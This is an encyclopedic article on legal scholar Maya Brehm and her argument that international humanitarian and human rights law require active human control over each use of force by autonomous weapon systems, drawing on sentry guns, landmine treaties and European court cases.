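# Maya Brehm on autonomous weapons and human control under international law

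## Who is Maya Brehm, and what is the debate on autonomous weapons about?

Maya Brehm is a specialist in the law of weapons and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect the victims of armed conflict. Earlier in her career she wrote on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, detect, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Her central claim is that the law requires people to control each attack. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), her study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, called for "active and constant" human control over every attack in war, and for even closer personal involvement when force is used to keep order.

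### Career

Brehm earned master's degrees in Geneva in international relations and in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Her thesis on arms transfers won the Prix Henry Dunant 2005. She worked for the ICRC as a protection delegate and then joined UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, where she led a project on explosive weapons.

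The main product of that project was Brehm's (2012) book *Protecting Civilians from the Effects of Explosive Weapons*, which surveyed the international rules on bombs, shells and rockets. She found them fragmentary, with transport codes, arms control treaties, terrorism conventions and the law of war each using different terms for much the same devices. One finding relates to her study of autonomous weapons five years later, which is largely about the line between normal life and armed conflict. Case law and national standards suggested that explosive weapons are generally unsuitable for policing, so a state that uses them crosses that line.

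By May 2014 Brehm was speaking for Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. She also wrote a report for the peace organisation PAX on three cases at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia about the shelling of Sarajevo, Zagreb and Knin. According to *Explosive weapons in international criminal tribunal cases*, an account of the report's launch by the campaign network INEW, she found that the military experts who testified broadly agreed on the weapons' wide effects and low accuracy but not on where acceptable use ends. She concluded that states needed a stricter rule. By April 2015 she was at the Geneva Academy. The biographical note to Brehm (2015), an article on explosive weapons and human rights, describes her as a researcher in weapons law there, a lecturer in humanitarian action and a consultant on disarmament. In November 2019 she wrote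 for Article 36 again.

Maya Brehm works in the ICRC's Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit, according to *Maya Brehm*, her contributor page on Just Security, an American law and security forum. The ICRC's page, also titled *Maya Brehm*, describes her current work there as concerning landmines, cluster munitions and other conventional weapons, and lists autonomous weapons only among her areas of expertise. Other institutions published her two main texts on autonomous weapons under her name, so the texts don't indicate the ICRC's position.

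Her recent public writing fits that description. In *Anti-personnel mines*, Droege and Brehm (2025) responded to Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which took effect in March 2025, and to several other states openly questioning whether to stay in the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, and Brehm argued that the usual justifications for these mines have little to do with battlefield realities, and that attempts to leave or get around the ban threaten IHL more widely.

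Mines are related to autonomous weapons. The victim's actions set off a mine, at a moment nobody chose. Brehm noted in 2017 that the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war describes mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

### What an autonomous weapon is

For her study, she described an AWS simply as a weapon system with sensors, algorithms and effectors, which deliver the force. One of her examples is the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun made by DoDaam and deployed in the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. The manufacturer advertises that it can detect a person three kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night, and that it can carry a 12.7mm machine gun, among other weapons. A human operator marks out the perimeter that the gun scans. The gun can then pick out and track a moving target, issue a warning and fire. The original version could do all of this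 automatically, but in the practice Brehm described in 2017, an operator had to unlock the firing ability.

Without an operator, the gun is an AWS in the full sense. Someone still decides to switch it on and chooses where, but does not know whom it will shoot or when. According to Boulanin, Davison and colleagues in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), the core problem is that the environment triggers the weapon, so the user does not choose the specific target, timing or location of the force that follows. *Targeting people* (2019), the policy note that Brehm wrote for the organisation Article 36, is based on the same feature. Sensors collect data, algorithms match the data to stored target profiles, and no human evaluates the data before the weapon applies force.

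States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The ICRC looks for autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and the US Defense Department has used nearly the same test. Britain proposed a far more demanding definition, which requires a system to understand "a high level of intent" and act on it. At a meeting in November 2017, France and Italy held that the term covers only future technology, while Egypt thought it could include existing systems. A government that adopts a definition as demanding as Britain's can say, as Britain did in 2015, that autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist", which leaves little to regulate. In 2017 Brehm thought it unhelpful to define the term tightly. For legal purposes the ICRC's test is more useful, because the legal difficulty begins when no person looks at the particular target, however sophisticated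 the machine is.

### Two bodies of law

Article 36's note summarises the four parts of IHL that matter most here. One is distinction, which means that attackers may direct force only at lawful targets. Among people, these are members of a state's armed forces and members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is protected.

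Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To respect both rules, attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and suspend or cancel an attack that would turn out disproportionate. Finally, nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers anyone in the enemy's power, anyone left defenceless by wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

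A soldier who walks towards the sentry gun with a rifle is a lawful target. If he drops the rifle and raises his hands, he stops being a lawful target, perhaps within a second or two. A farmer who carries a rifle as protection against wolves is not a lawful target.

The main targeting rules apply to each "attack", which IHL defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Most commentators think that one attack can include separate uses of force against several targets. If a sentry gun fires at ten people during one night, a rule requiring human control over every attack would require much less control if the shootings counted as one attack rather than ten.

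International human rights law (IHRL) binds states towards people within their jurisdiction in peace and in war. IHL lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status, although lawyers dispute whether soldiers may kill a combatant they could easily capture. But under IHRL, membership of a group is never enough to justify lethal force. Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), the notice that launched Brehm's study, states that potentially lethal force in law enforcement must be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate in the specific circumstances.

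In her earlier work on explosive weapons, Brehm cites a case that shows what this requires of a state. Missiles from a Russian military helicopter killed two farmers in Ingushetia, and the European Court of Human Rights criticised the command centre for failing to ask the pilots how good the visibility was, whether people lived in the area, whether the crew had come under attack, and whether the situation was urgent. Before a shot is fired, someone has to ask such questions and someone has to be able to answer them. Judgments like this one give a lawyer reason to doubt that IHL alone can settle the legality of a gun that fires by itself, as *Defending the Boundary* goes on to argue.

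### The Geneva talks and "meaningful human control"

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons through protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so a few reluctant governments can hold up an agreement.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came to dominate the talks. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the organisation Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate and trace it to a series of papers that began with one on British policy in April 2013. That November, Article 36 sent CCW delegates a memorandum on the subject. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply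 force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, is not really exercising control. Part of the phrase's appeal was that governments could discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

The CCW held its first informal meeting of experts in May 2014, with 87 states taking part. Article 36 urged them to concentrate on control "over individual attacks", and Brehm explained this approach at a lunchtime side event on 14 May, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015). The organisation's director, Nash, took the same position the next day, telling delegates that IHL requires human commanders to judge the legality of individual attacks case by case (*Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems,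 15 May 2014*). Article 36 therefore already held the core of Brehm's 2017 position three years earlier; her study added a long legal argument for it and a discussion of human rights. Also in May 2014, Brehm took part in an expert meeting on meaningful human control, according to the acknowledgements in UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*.

She was on the official programme of the second meeting, in April 2015. In *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham (2015) lists her as one of four expert presenters in a 14 April session on the characteristics of autonomous weapons. The file of her talk is titled "Presentation on MHC". Ten of the 30 presenters that year were women, up from none in 2014. Welsh (2015), in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'*, names her among the supporters of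 meaningful human control.

The idea had broad but weak support. Of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate, 18 expressed interest in it. France found it "too vague", India said that its doubts had deepened, and the United States preferred to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment". People did interpret the phrase differently. Welsh reported that some took it to mean human oversight of each targeting action in real time, while others thought that limits set in advance might be enough. A sentry gun that fires within a perimeter drawn by its operator would fail the first standard but could meet the second. Article 36 did not claim to have a finished standard either. In its remarks to the meeting, it described the concept as a way of structuring debate and denied that it was a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons (Article 36, 2015).

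After a third informal meeting in April 2016, the parties decided in December 2016 to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body chaired by India. Brehm's study appeared in May 2017, with support from the Swiss foreign ministry, and she presented it as a contribution to the new group's work. In the Geneva Academy's notice, she called it "particularly timely" and said the GGE was well placed to write an explicit legal duty of meaningful human control.

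When the group met that November, Acheson (2017) reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that every state taking part thought some degree of human control necessary. At least 20 wanted a prohibition, while Israel, Russia, Turkey, Britain and the United States opposed one. Ireland raised the use of autonomous weapons by police, which a treaty about warfare does not cover, and saw value in taking that question to other bodies such as the UN Human Rights Council. This is awkward for Brehm's programme, because the forum she was addressing had little to do with the body of law she emphasized most.

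After that, states mostly produced statements and proposals. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument, which major military powers opposed. In 2019 the GGE affirmed 11 guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Boulanin and colleagues point out that it also conceded that the type and degree of human involvement needed further clarification. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that year that meaningful human control was still "little more than an empty box".

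Brehm next took up a narrower question in her note *Targeting people*, which argued for a ban on using autonomous weapons against human beings. Moyes (2019) announced the note in *Autonomous weapons* on 13 November 2019, during that week's meeting of the CCW parties. She then served as one of five peer reviewers of the 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues, a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). She is also thanked for comments in a further report on autonomous weapons and IHL (SIPRI, 2021). In both reports, the authors take sole responsibility for the contents, so neither can count as a statement of her views.

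### Her outlook

In *Defending the Boundary*, Brehm observes that groups in this debate hold different visions of how military technology develops and what society can do about it. Commentators who expect autonomy to make war more moral and more lawful tend to regard autonomous weapons as inevitable and a ban as futile. Brehm counts herself among those who see the weapons as part of "a broader trend of automated killing" and who worry about military technologies and habits of thought spreading into civilian life. People in this group tend to dispute that the weapons are inevitable and to see a preventive ban as a way to shape what engineers build.

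Her example offers limited support for that view. DoDaam built a gun that could fire by itself, then added the human lock because its customers were uneasy, so customers' wishes did shape the technology. But the company's engineers told a journalist that the requirement was "a temporary state" and that they meant to increase the gun's automatic functions. A safeguard that exists because buyers ask for it can disappear when they stop asking, which is a reason both to want a legal rule and to take claims of inevitability seriously.

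## Which law applies when a weapon selects its own targets?

In *Defending the Boundary*, Brehm argued that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, would never be the only law governing the use of an autonomous weapon system, and in many cases would not even be the main one. Most legal writing on these weapons is about whether they could comply with IHL, but Brehm argued that it must first be established that IHL applies. Human rights law governs the use of force in peacetime and much of what armies do in wartime, such as running checkpoints, guarding prisoners and patrolling borders.

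Which law applies matters a great deal because only IHL accepts a person's status as a reason to attack. A machine that recognises uniforms might be able to follow a rule based on status. It is much harder to automate a judgment about what a particular person is doing and whether anything short of shooting him would stop him.

### Why she chose a sentry gun

Brehm tested the thesis on what she called a sentry-AWS, a weapon that guards a border, a perimeter or a zone. Supporters of autonomy tend to present such weapons as defensive, limited and therefore acceptable, while few commentators defend a "hunter-killer" machine that roams without limits. So Brehm chose the case her opponents felt most confident about. She also did not have to guess about future technology, because courts had already ruled on minefields, fences and border guards.

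Besides the Korean border, the Super aEgis II reportedly guarded a royal palace and three airbases in the Emirates, a weapons store in Qatar, and airports, power plants and pipelines elsewhere. Hardly any of these sites is a battlefield, which helped her argument.

Her other main example was Sentry Tech, a chain of remotely operated machine-gun stations along Israel's border with Gaza. In 2017 an operator still checked each target through the station's camera and pulled the trigger, although one press report described the eventual aim as a "closed-loop" system without human intervention. Israel reportedly wanted "automated kill zones" 1,500 metres deep. The Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem alleged that soldiers were free to fire at anybody who entered the no-go areas near the fence. Those areas were not clearly marked or fenced on the Gaza side, and about 35 percent of the Strip's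 farmland lay within 1,500 metres of the border. After one shooting in 2010, it was unclear from a news report whether the casualties were farmers or gunmen.

An engineer at Samsung, which made another Korean sentry gun, gave the usual justification for using such guns in the Demilitarized Zone: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." That presumption is fairly plausible in a strip of land that thousands of soldiers keep empty, but much less plausible in a field where people grow food.

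### Human rights duties beyond the border

A gun on a border can shoot people on the other side. Human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", which normally means its own territory. It is therefore unclear whether they protect a foreigner whom the gun's sensors detect across the border. Brehm notes that customary human rights law, which binds all states, protects life in almost the same terms. The uncertainty therefore mainly affects whether victims can take their case to a treaty court or committee.

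The European Court of Human Rights had not been consistent. In *Banković* (2001), it held that NATO's aerial bombing did not bring the people bombed within the jurisdiction of the bombing states. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), it found that Britain did have jurisdiction over people killed during its security operations in Iraq, because it was exercising public powers there. *Jaloud* (2014) concerned a death at a checkpoint in south-eastern Iraq. The Netherlands had taken responsibility for security in the area, and the Court found that it had jurisdiction even though Dutch soldiers did not man the checkpoint.

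Scholars disagreed about what this meant for remote weapons. Milanovic read *Al-Skeini* as excluding drone strikes, since a state that only flies over an area controls neither the territory nor the people in it. Melzer argued that a state with enough power to carry out a targeted killing has enough power to respect the victim's right to life. But he was writing about victims whom a person had individually selected, whereas an autonomous weapon looks for a type of target. Rosén relied on the drone's long surveillance and instant firepower, which let a state see and know the people below, but the operator of an autonomous weapon may not see or know them.

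Brehm nevertheless concluded that people within range of an AWS "must" fall within the user state's jurisdiction. They live under surveillance and the threat of attack by a machine whose criteria they don't know and which they may be unable to escape. She added that a state should not be able to avoid its duties by adopting a technology that reduces human control. This is a good reason for courts to develop the law toward her view, but it doesn't show that they had done so by 2017. In her summary, she is more cautious and calls the matter uncertain. *Jaloud* also gives her limited support. Dutch personnel were at the checkpoint, to observe and advise by their government's account, and a gun that fires with no one nearby is a harder case.

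In a later case about an airstrike in Afghanistan, Germany and five other European states cited *Banković* and argued that a strike is an "instantaneous extraterritorial act" that creates no jurisdiction (Strasbourg Observers, 2021). A shot from an automatic gun fits that description at least as well. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* that the active phase of fighting ruled out the control that jurisdiction requires.

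Four years later the law moved towards Brehm's position. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that victims of Russia's military attacks in Ukraine were within Russia's jurisdiction. ULAG, a Ukrainian human rights group, said this had been the debatable part of the case, and Strasbourg Observers (2025) called the judgment a watershed in how the Convention applies to hostilities. But three months later, in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the Court again found no jurisdiction during the five days of active fighting in the 2008 war in Georgia, though it faulted Russia for failing to investigate a photojournalist's death in those days. A state that installs an autonomous gun to guard a quiet border now has a weaker argument that the Convention doesn't apply than it had in 2017, but the opening days of a war may still fall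 outside the Convention.

### Can a gun start a war?

Suppose a sentry gun on a peacetime border has too long a range and kills two soldiers of the neighbouring state. If that starts an international armed conflict, IHL applies between the two countries, and their soldiers may attack each other on sight.

Most scholars think any military operation on another state's territory without its consent could start such a conflict, however brief the violence. In 2010 a committee of the International Law Association set a stricter test, requiring organised and intense fighting. Brehm focused on a different condition, *animus belligerendi*, the state's intent to wage war. She relied mainly on a doctoral thesis by Carron, who argued that force must be causally linked to that intent. On this view, which the ICRC shares, a mistake or an act beyond an agent's authority does not start a war. Carron thought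 even the explosion of a mine might be too remote from the decision to lay it.

Brehm applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. If nobody deployed the gun to engage in hostilities, it cannot start an international armed conflict "on its own", even if the state is responsible for what the gun does. The two deaths remain a matter for human rights law, under which the state would have to show that the shooting was absolutely necessary. She also appealed to the idea that any doubt about whether a war exists should be resolved in favour of peace.

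Her answer depends on the deploying state's intent, which the other side can't see. Carron conceded that a state under attack may justifiably presume hostile intent, and Brehm accepted that deploying such a gun carries a real risk of escalation. For some hours or days, one government might treat the incident as a malfunction while its neighbour treats it as the start of a war. Brehm also doesn't resolve the problem that states put guns on tense borders to repel soldiers as well as to stop smugglers. A government that planned for both would struggle to claim that it never intended the gun to fight soldiers.

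### Policing in the middle of a war

During a war, the permissive rules of IHL apply only to hostilities. Force is part of hostilities if its purpose is to support one party to the conflict by harming another, a link that lawyers call the belligerent nexus. For example, a soldier who shoots at an advancing enemy unit is taking part in hostilities, but a soldier who uses force to stop a thief at a power station is not.

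Brehm looks to the purpose for which a person switched the gun on. Lawyers may presume the nexus for the shots that follow if the purpose was to fight the enemy, but not if it was to secure a power plant, a prison or a border. In those cases, the stricter rules of law enforcement continue to apply. She draws support from work on cyber warfare, in which experts proposed that a party must control an object before it counts as that party's means of warfare. On that view, the internet does not become a weapon merely because it connects an attacker to a target.

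Many of the experts at an ICRC meeting in 2012 thought that the target's status, function or conduct should determine which law applies. On their view, an enemy soldier is a lawful target wherever he is, including at the gate of a power station far from the front. Others gave weight to the attacker's degree of control. Gaggioli and Kolb would apply the rules on hostilities only if the person is a lawful target, the violence is intense and the state lacks the control it would need to make an arrest. Brehm leaned towards this second group. She therefore requires human control over the gun before it can be used as a means of warfare, but control over the surroundings makes it more likely that the rules on policing apply.

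Most of those experts did not regard control over an area as decisive, so she was defending a minority view. The purpose test is also easy to manipulate. A gun outside a power station in wartime keeps out both thieves and saboteurs, and a government that wants the looser rules can say it had saboteurs in mind. As a safeguard, Brehm requires people to notice when the situation changes and adjust the operation. That is sensible, but it makes the original purpose less important than what the operators know later.

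On jurisdiction, Brehm thinks a state cannot escape its duties by arguing that no human chose the target. But on whether a war has started and whether an act has a belligerent nexus, she treats the lack of a human decision as a reason not to apply IHL. These positions are compatible, because jurisdiction concerns power over people and the other two issues concern intent. However, each position widens the reach of human rights law, and a defence ministry's lawyer could resolve the same doubts the other way.

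### The duty to individuate force

Brehm argues that if human rights law applies, each use of force needs its own justification, based on the particular person and the circumstances at that moment. She calls this the need to individuate force, and she derives it mostly from cases about borders.

Between 1961 and 1989, East Germany used mines and "automatic-fire" devices to stop people fleeing to the West. The devices were fragmentation mines triggered by tripwires, though many people believed they were automatic guns. Klaus Dieter Baumgarten, the former head of the border troops, later argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that international law did not prohibit mines along a border at the time, and that high fences and warning signs kept people from entering by accident. Brehm was struck by how closely his defense resembled the case for sentry guns.

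The European Court rejected similar arguments from former East German leaders in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). It objected to the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of the devices and to the guards' categorical orders to "annihilate border violators". It found that the deaths were in no sense the result of absolutely necessary force. The language is strong, but the leaders were contesting their criminal convictions, so the Court was not ruling on automatic weapons in general. East Germany was also locking in almost its whole population, which is far harder to justify than keeping intruders out of a nuclear plant.

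*Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006) is closer to that situation. Turkish forces had laid mines around their station to protect themselves, and a boy lost a leg when he followed his sheep into the minefield. The Court didn't dispute the purpose of the mines or suggest that Turkey had meant to hurt the boy. The minefield had a fence and signs, and the authorities had warned the villagers, but the Court found these measures "clearly insufficient", especially as the mines lay on the village's grazing land. Brehm inferred that if almost anyone can trigger a weapon, the state must effectively keep out everyone whom it may not lawfully kill. Even the Korean zone falls short of that standard, since defectors from the North and at least one civilian from the South have crossed it. She acknowledged that the judgment is a somewhat weak precedent, because the Court cited a treaty that did not exist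 when the boy was hurt.

Brehm argues that a better fence, or a gun that could tell a shepherd from a gunman, wouldn't solve the problem, because the right to life belongs to everyone, including people who climb over fences on purpose. *Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005), about a killing along the buffer zone in Cyprus, supports her. Neither a person's failure to obey a warning nor his suspected possession of a weapon relieved the authorities of the duty to assess whether lethal force was absolutely necessary. In a later Cypriot case, an enemy uniform didn't relieve them of it either. A fence can reduce the number of people who come near the gun, but it doesn't show whether the person in front of the gun is about to kill someone.

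Automation also weakens the usual justification for shooting. A guard may fire to save his own life, but if a machine replaces him, his life is no longer at risk. Brehm states less clearly that this argument doesn't apply when other people are in danger. A man carrying a bomb towards a barracks still threatens the people asleep inside, and a gun might be the only way to stop him in time.

Even then, Brehm would not leave the decision to use force to a programme written in advance. Following the legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti, she objects that such a programme treats the victim as a hypothetical case, before anyone knows the circumstances. She concludes that a person must be actively involved each time the weapon uses force. She leaves room for one narrow exception, proposed by the former UN investigator Christof Heyns. Police might identify a hostage-taker and let a machine choose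 when to fire, because a human sniper would be too slow. People would already have judged the use of force against that person in that place, and would supervise throughout.

### One gun in three places

The effect of these rules is easiest to see in an example in which a man walks at night towards a single gun set to fire at any human shape that crosses a line.

On a peacetime border, he could be a smuggler, a refugee or a soldier from the neighbouring country, and none of these is enough to justify killing him. Even if he saw the sign, shooting him is lawful only if he poses an imminent threat to somebody's life and nothing less forceful will stop him. The gun's setting does not account for either condition.

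Around a prisoner-of-war camp, the man may well be an enemy soldier in an armed conflict, but he is now in his captors' hands. Brehm regards an automatic gun around the camp as unlawful under both human rights law and IHL. The Third Geneva Convention treats the use of weapons against escaping prisoners as "an extreme measure", and guards must always give warnings first. An authoritative commentary from 1960 adds that guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses an established "death line". This is the firmest of her three results because it doesn't depend on a broad theory of human rights in wartime.

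Around a base in active fighting, the rules on hostilities presumably apply, and the man can be a lawful target if he belongs to the enemy's forces. Brehm accepts that an AWS has some lawful uses here, and is most comfortable with a gun that operates for a short time, over a restricted area, against objects such as enemy tanks. A human shape is a harder case because the man may be a civilian or may be trying to surrender. The state's human rights duties also continue in the background. If the state uses sensors to monitor and record the whole area, it can't easily claim that it didn't know who was there. And if the fighting moves away and the garrison could safely arrest him, Brehm would require it to return to the rules of policing.

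### How far the thesis reaches

Brehm's claim that human rights law continues to apply in wartime is stronger than her claim that IHL is "often" secondary. The first is now widely held, and the prisoner-of-war camp shows that not every gun in a war zone is used to fight the war. The second depends on where states deploy these weapons. The palaces and pipelines on the manufacturer's list support it, but a weapon built to attack tanks would not.

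The CCW's restriction to warfare is a more practical problem. Its members could adopt every safeguard Brehm wanted, and the rules still would not cover an automatic gun at a pipeline in peacetime. Brehm knew of this limit but still urged delegates to consider human rights law. Some governments also reject her premise about duties abroad. The United States, for example, denies that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights applies outside its territory.

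Much of her case law comes from one regional court that has no jurisdiction over South Korea or Israel, which use the weapons in her two main examples. Both countries are parties to the UN treaty, which also prohibits arbitrary killing, but for them the court's judgments about East Germany and Cyprus are persuasive at most. Her best non-European source is a 2015 comment by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which stated that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. Such comments carry authority but do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case.

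Support of this kind has grown since. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists two statements by the UN Human Rights Committee. In 2019 the Committee said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. In 2020 it added that police must never use fully autonomous weapons with lethal force against people at an assembly.

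The report starts from a position close to Brehm's. It observes that states have mostly viewed these weapons through IHL because they met under the CCW, although police are likely to use them too. It examines six rights and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy. It calls for a treaty that covers both war and policing, and proposes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force", a phrase chosen to include both. The organisations handed out the report at a UN General Assembly meeting in May 2025, which at least two dozen states outside the CCW attended. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the Assembly gives human rights a fuller hearing than the CCW does. The organisation was still pressing its human rights concerns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

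On the right to life, however, the 2025 report relies heavily on the limits of machines. It questions whether they could ever read intentions, weigh proportionality or calm a suspect as well as a person can. These doubts rest on predictions about engineering, which better machines could prove wrong. Brehm's argument depends less on such predictions, because she holds that the law gives the duty to judge to human beings, however capable the weapon is.

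The Human Rights Watch report also concedes that in armed conflict, IHL is the more specific law and determines which killings in combat are arbitrary. If that is right, human rights law adds little to the decision to fire at an enemy soldier during a battle. It adds more before and after the shot, through duties to plan operations carefully, investigate deaths and give victims a remedy. How closely people must control the weapon during the battle then depends mainly on IHL's rules on attack.

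## How much human control does she say the law demands?

IHL's rules on attack don't mention autonomy, so Brehm had to work out how much control they require. She argues that the people who use an AWS must have the opportunity and the capacity to judge whether they are complying with the law, and to take whatever steps it then requires of them, before or after any harm. On this reading, "meaningful human control", the phrase that dominated the Geneva talks, covers everything a person needs to obey existing rules. Obeying the rule on surrender, for instance, requires someone who would notice a man raising his hands and could stop the gun in time.

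An AWS makes this harder because its users can't fully predict what it will do. The weapon works from a model of its surroundings, and it may behave unexpectedly if they change in a way the model doesn't account for. Prediction is even harder for swarms, whose collective behaviour emerges from many small interactions, and for systems that learn.

### Legal duties bind people

Brehm's main premise is that legal duties bind people and that a machine calculates but does not apply law. A computer can work out where an artillery shell will land. But someone has to interpret a vague standard, and defend that interpretation to others, to decide whether twelve likely civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the destruction of a radar station. She was sceptical when two Dutch advisory bodies wrote in 2015 that autonomous weapons would be unable to apply IHL independently for at least ten years,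 because the forecast implied that a complex enough calculation could one day count as applying the law.

The claim that legal duties bind people is hardly controversial. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war also says that the rules on attack impose obligations on persons, not weapons. But it says that no rule specifically prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons. The two positions are consistent, because a person may use a tool to carry out a duty. If the duties bind people, they can't excuse themselves by saying that the machine made the decision, but this doesn't show how closely a person's own judgement must be connected to the shot.

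Whether a machine could ever do the equivalent of applying law is more contentious. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Brehm cites for the opposite view, was convinced that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. If he is right, she can still reply that a correct result is different from a legal judgement, though the civilians near the radar station may care more about the result.

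### Landmines and the limits of control

Brehm uses landmines to show that control doesn't have to be total. States that joined a 1996 protocol to the CCW accepted duties to record where they lay mines, fence and mark the mined areas, make the mines inoperable by technical means and clear them after a certain time. They kept some control by limiting where and for how long a mine could explode.

Some states soon concluded that such limits could not adequately control the harm to people's lives and livelihoods, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The technology had changed little, so those governments must have changed their view of how much control they considered enough.

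Supporters of AWS can point to 1996, when states tolerated a weapon that nobody controls at the moment it kills, as long as users restricted it. Opponents can point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The comparison is imperfect, because a mine reacts to a soldier and a child alike, whereas an AWS might tell them apart. But Brehm notes that a mobile AWS with many sensors and broad settings could endanger far more people than a mine does.

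### What counts as one attack?

Because the main targeting rules apply to each attack, the amount of human control they demand depends on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines "attack" without specifying when one begins or ends, or how large it can be. Its drafters had faced a similar problem with mines, and reportedly took the view that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person, but they didn't clarify when the danger becomes direct. Brehm shows that this view can lead to two very different results.

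On a narrow reading, an AWS directly endangers someone each time it selects a target, or perhaps each time it detects one. Each such moment is then a separate attack, which someone has to check for distinction, proportionality and precautions. A weapon that waits for those checks is no longer selecting and attacking targets on its own. Brehm accepts that this reading leaves "little to no room" for AWS, and adds in a footnote that such a strict rule may well be justified.

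On a wide reading, a single attack begins when somebody activates the weapon against the enemy, and it endangers everyone and everything that might match the target settings. The philosopher Robert Sparrow took this view, writing that launching an AWS means attacking all the targets it might strike. Several states, including Britain, also said in reservations to the treaty that one attack can include a series of engagements. But the person who activates the weapon may not know how many acts of violence will follow, or in what circumstances, so he can't estimate the civilian harm or identify the military advantage he has to weigh it against.

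Two invented cases make the difference clearer. In the first, a commander sends an AWS set to attack tanks over one square kilometre of open ground for one hour, and eight enemy tanks are there. In the second, a commander activates an AWS set to attack human shapes, leaving it active for a week over a wide area with roads and villages.

The narrow reading is needlessly strict about the tanks. The commander would need to make eight new legal judgements, although he has studied the ground and nothing on it has changed. The wide reading lets each commander make one assessment at the start. That assessment may hold for the tanks, because an enemy tank is a military objective by its nature, and for one hour on a small piece of ground the commander can reasonably presume that destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The other commander's assessment would have to cover a whole week, in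 which farmers will go out to their fields, soldiers will surrender or lie wounded, and the fighting may move elsewhere. No commander can judge in advance whether a person in a field several days later will be a lawful target.

Brehm doesn't settle on either definition. She argues that an attack must be bounded tightly enough in space and time for people to apply the targeting rules to it. Some commentators move the legal assessment back to the decision to deploy the weapon. She fears that this will let the concept of attack keep expanding as the weapons' endurance and range increase.

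She finds some support in the existing rules for limits on time and area. Proportionality, for example, compares civilian harm with a "concrete and direct" military advantage, which fits poorly with an advantage spread over a week and a region. But the treaty doesn't set a maximum number of hours or kilometres, and she concedes that explicit restrictions may be necessary. She also cites a footnote in the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes as contrary authority.

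### Targeting by category

The tanks are the easier case partly because IHL permits categorical targeting, which is the use of force against people because they belong to a class such as combatants. This is also why Brehm finds more room for AWS in hostilities than in policing.

However, the law defines these classes, while a sensor detects only heat, shape and movement. A combatant who surrenders may no longer be attacked but keeps the same shape. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on the circumstances at that time and place. Brehm recalls that "signature strikes", in which drones attacked people who matched a pattern of behaviour, were similarly criticised because the patterns did not correspond exactly to the legal definitions of a target. Even for objects, states in the 1970s rejected a fixed list of lawful targets in favour of a definition that requires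 someone to consider the context. Categorical targeting therefore gives an AWS some lawful uses, but someone still has to notice when the category no longer fits.

### What people must do

Brehm concludes that in the conduct of hostilities, people must exercise "active and constant" control over every individual attack, meaning control that is continuous, or at least frequent and periodic. They must also limit each attack in space and time so that they can recognise changing circumstances and adjust the operation promptly. Outside hostilities, where human rights law requires a separate justification for each use of force, they must be continuously, actively and personally engaged whenever force is used.

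The commander in the tank case would thus have to watch the attack, or check it often enough to stop it if a convoy of refugees appeared, but he wouldn't have to approve each of the eight shots. In policing, however, a person would have to be involved each time a weapon was used.

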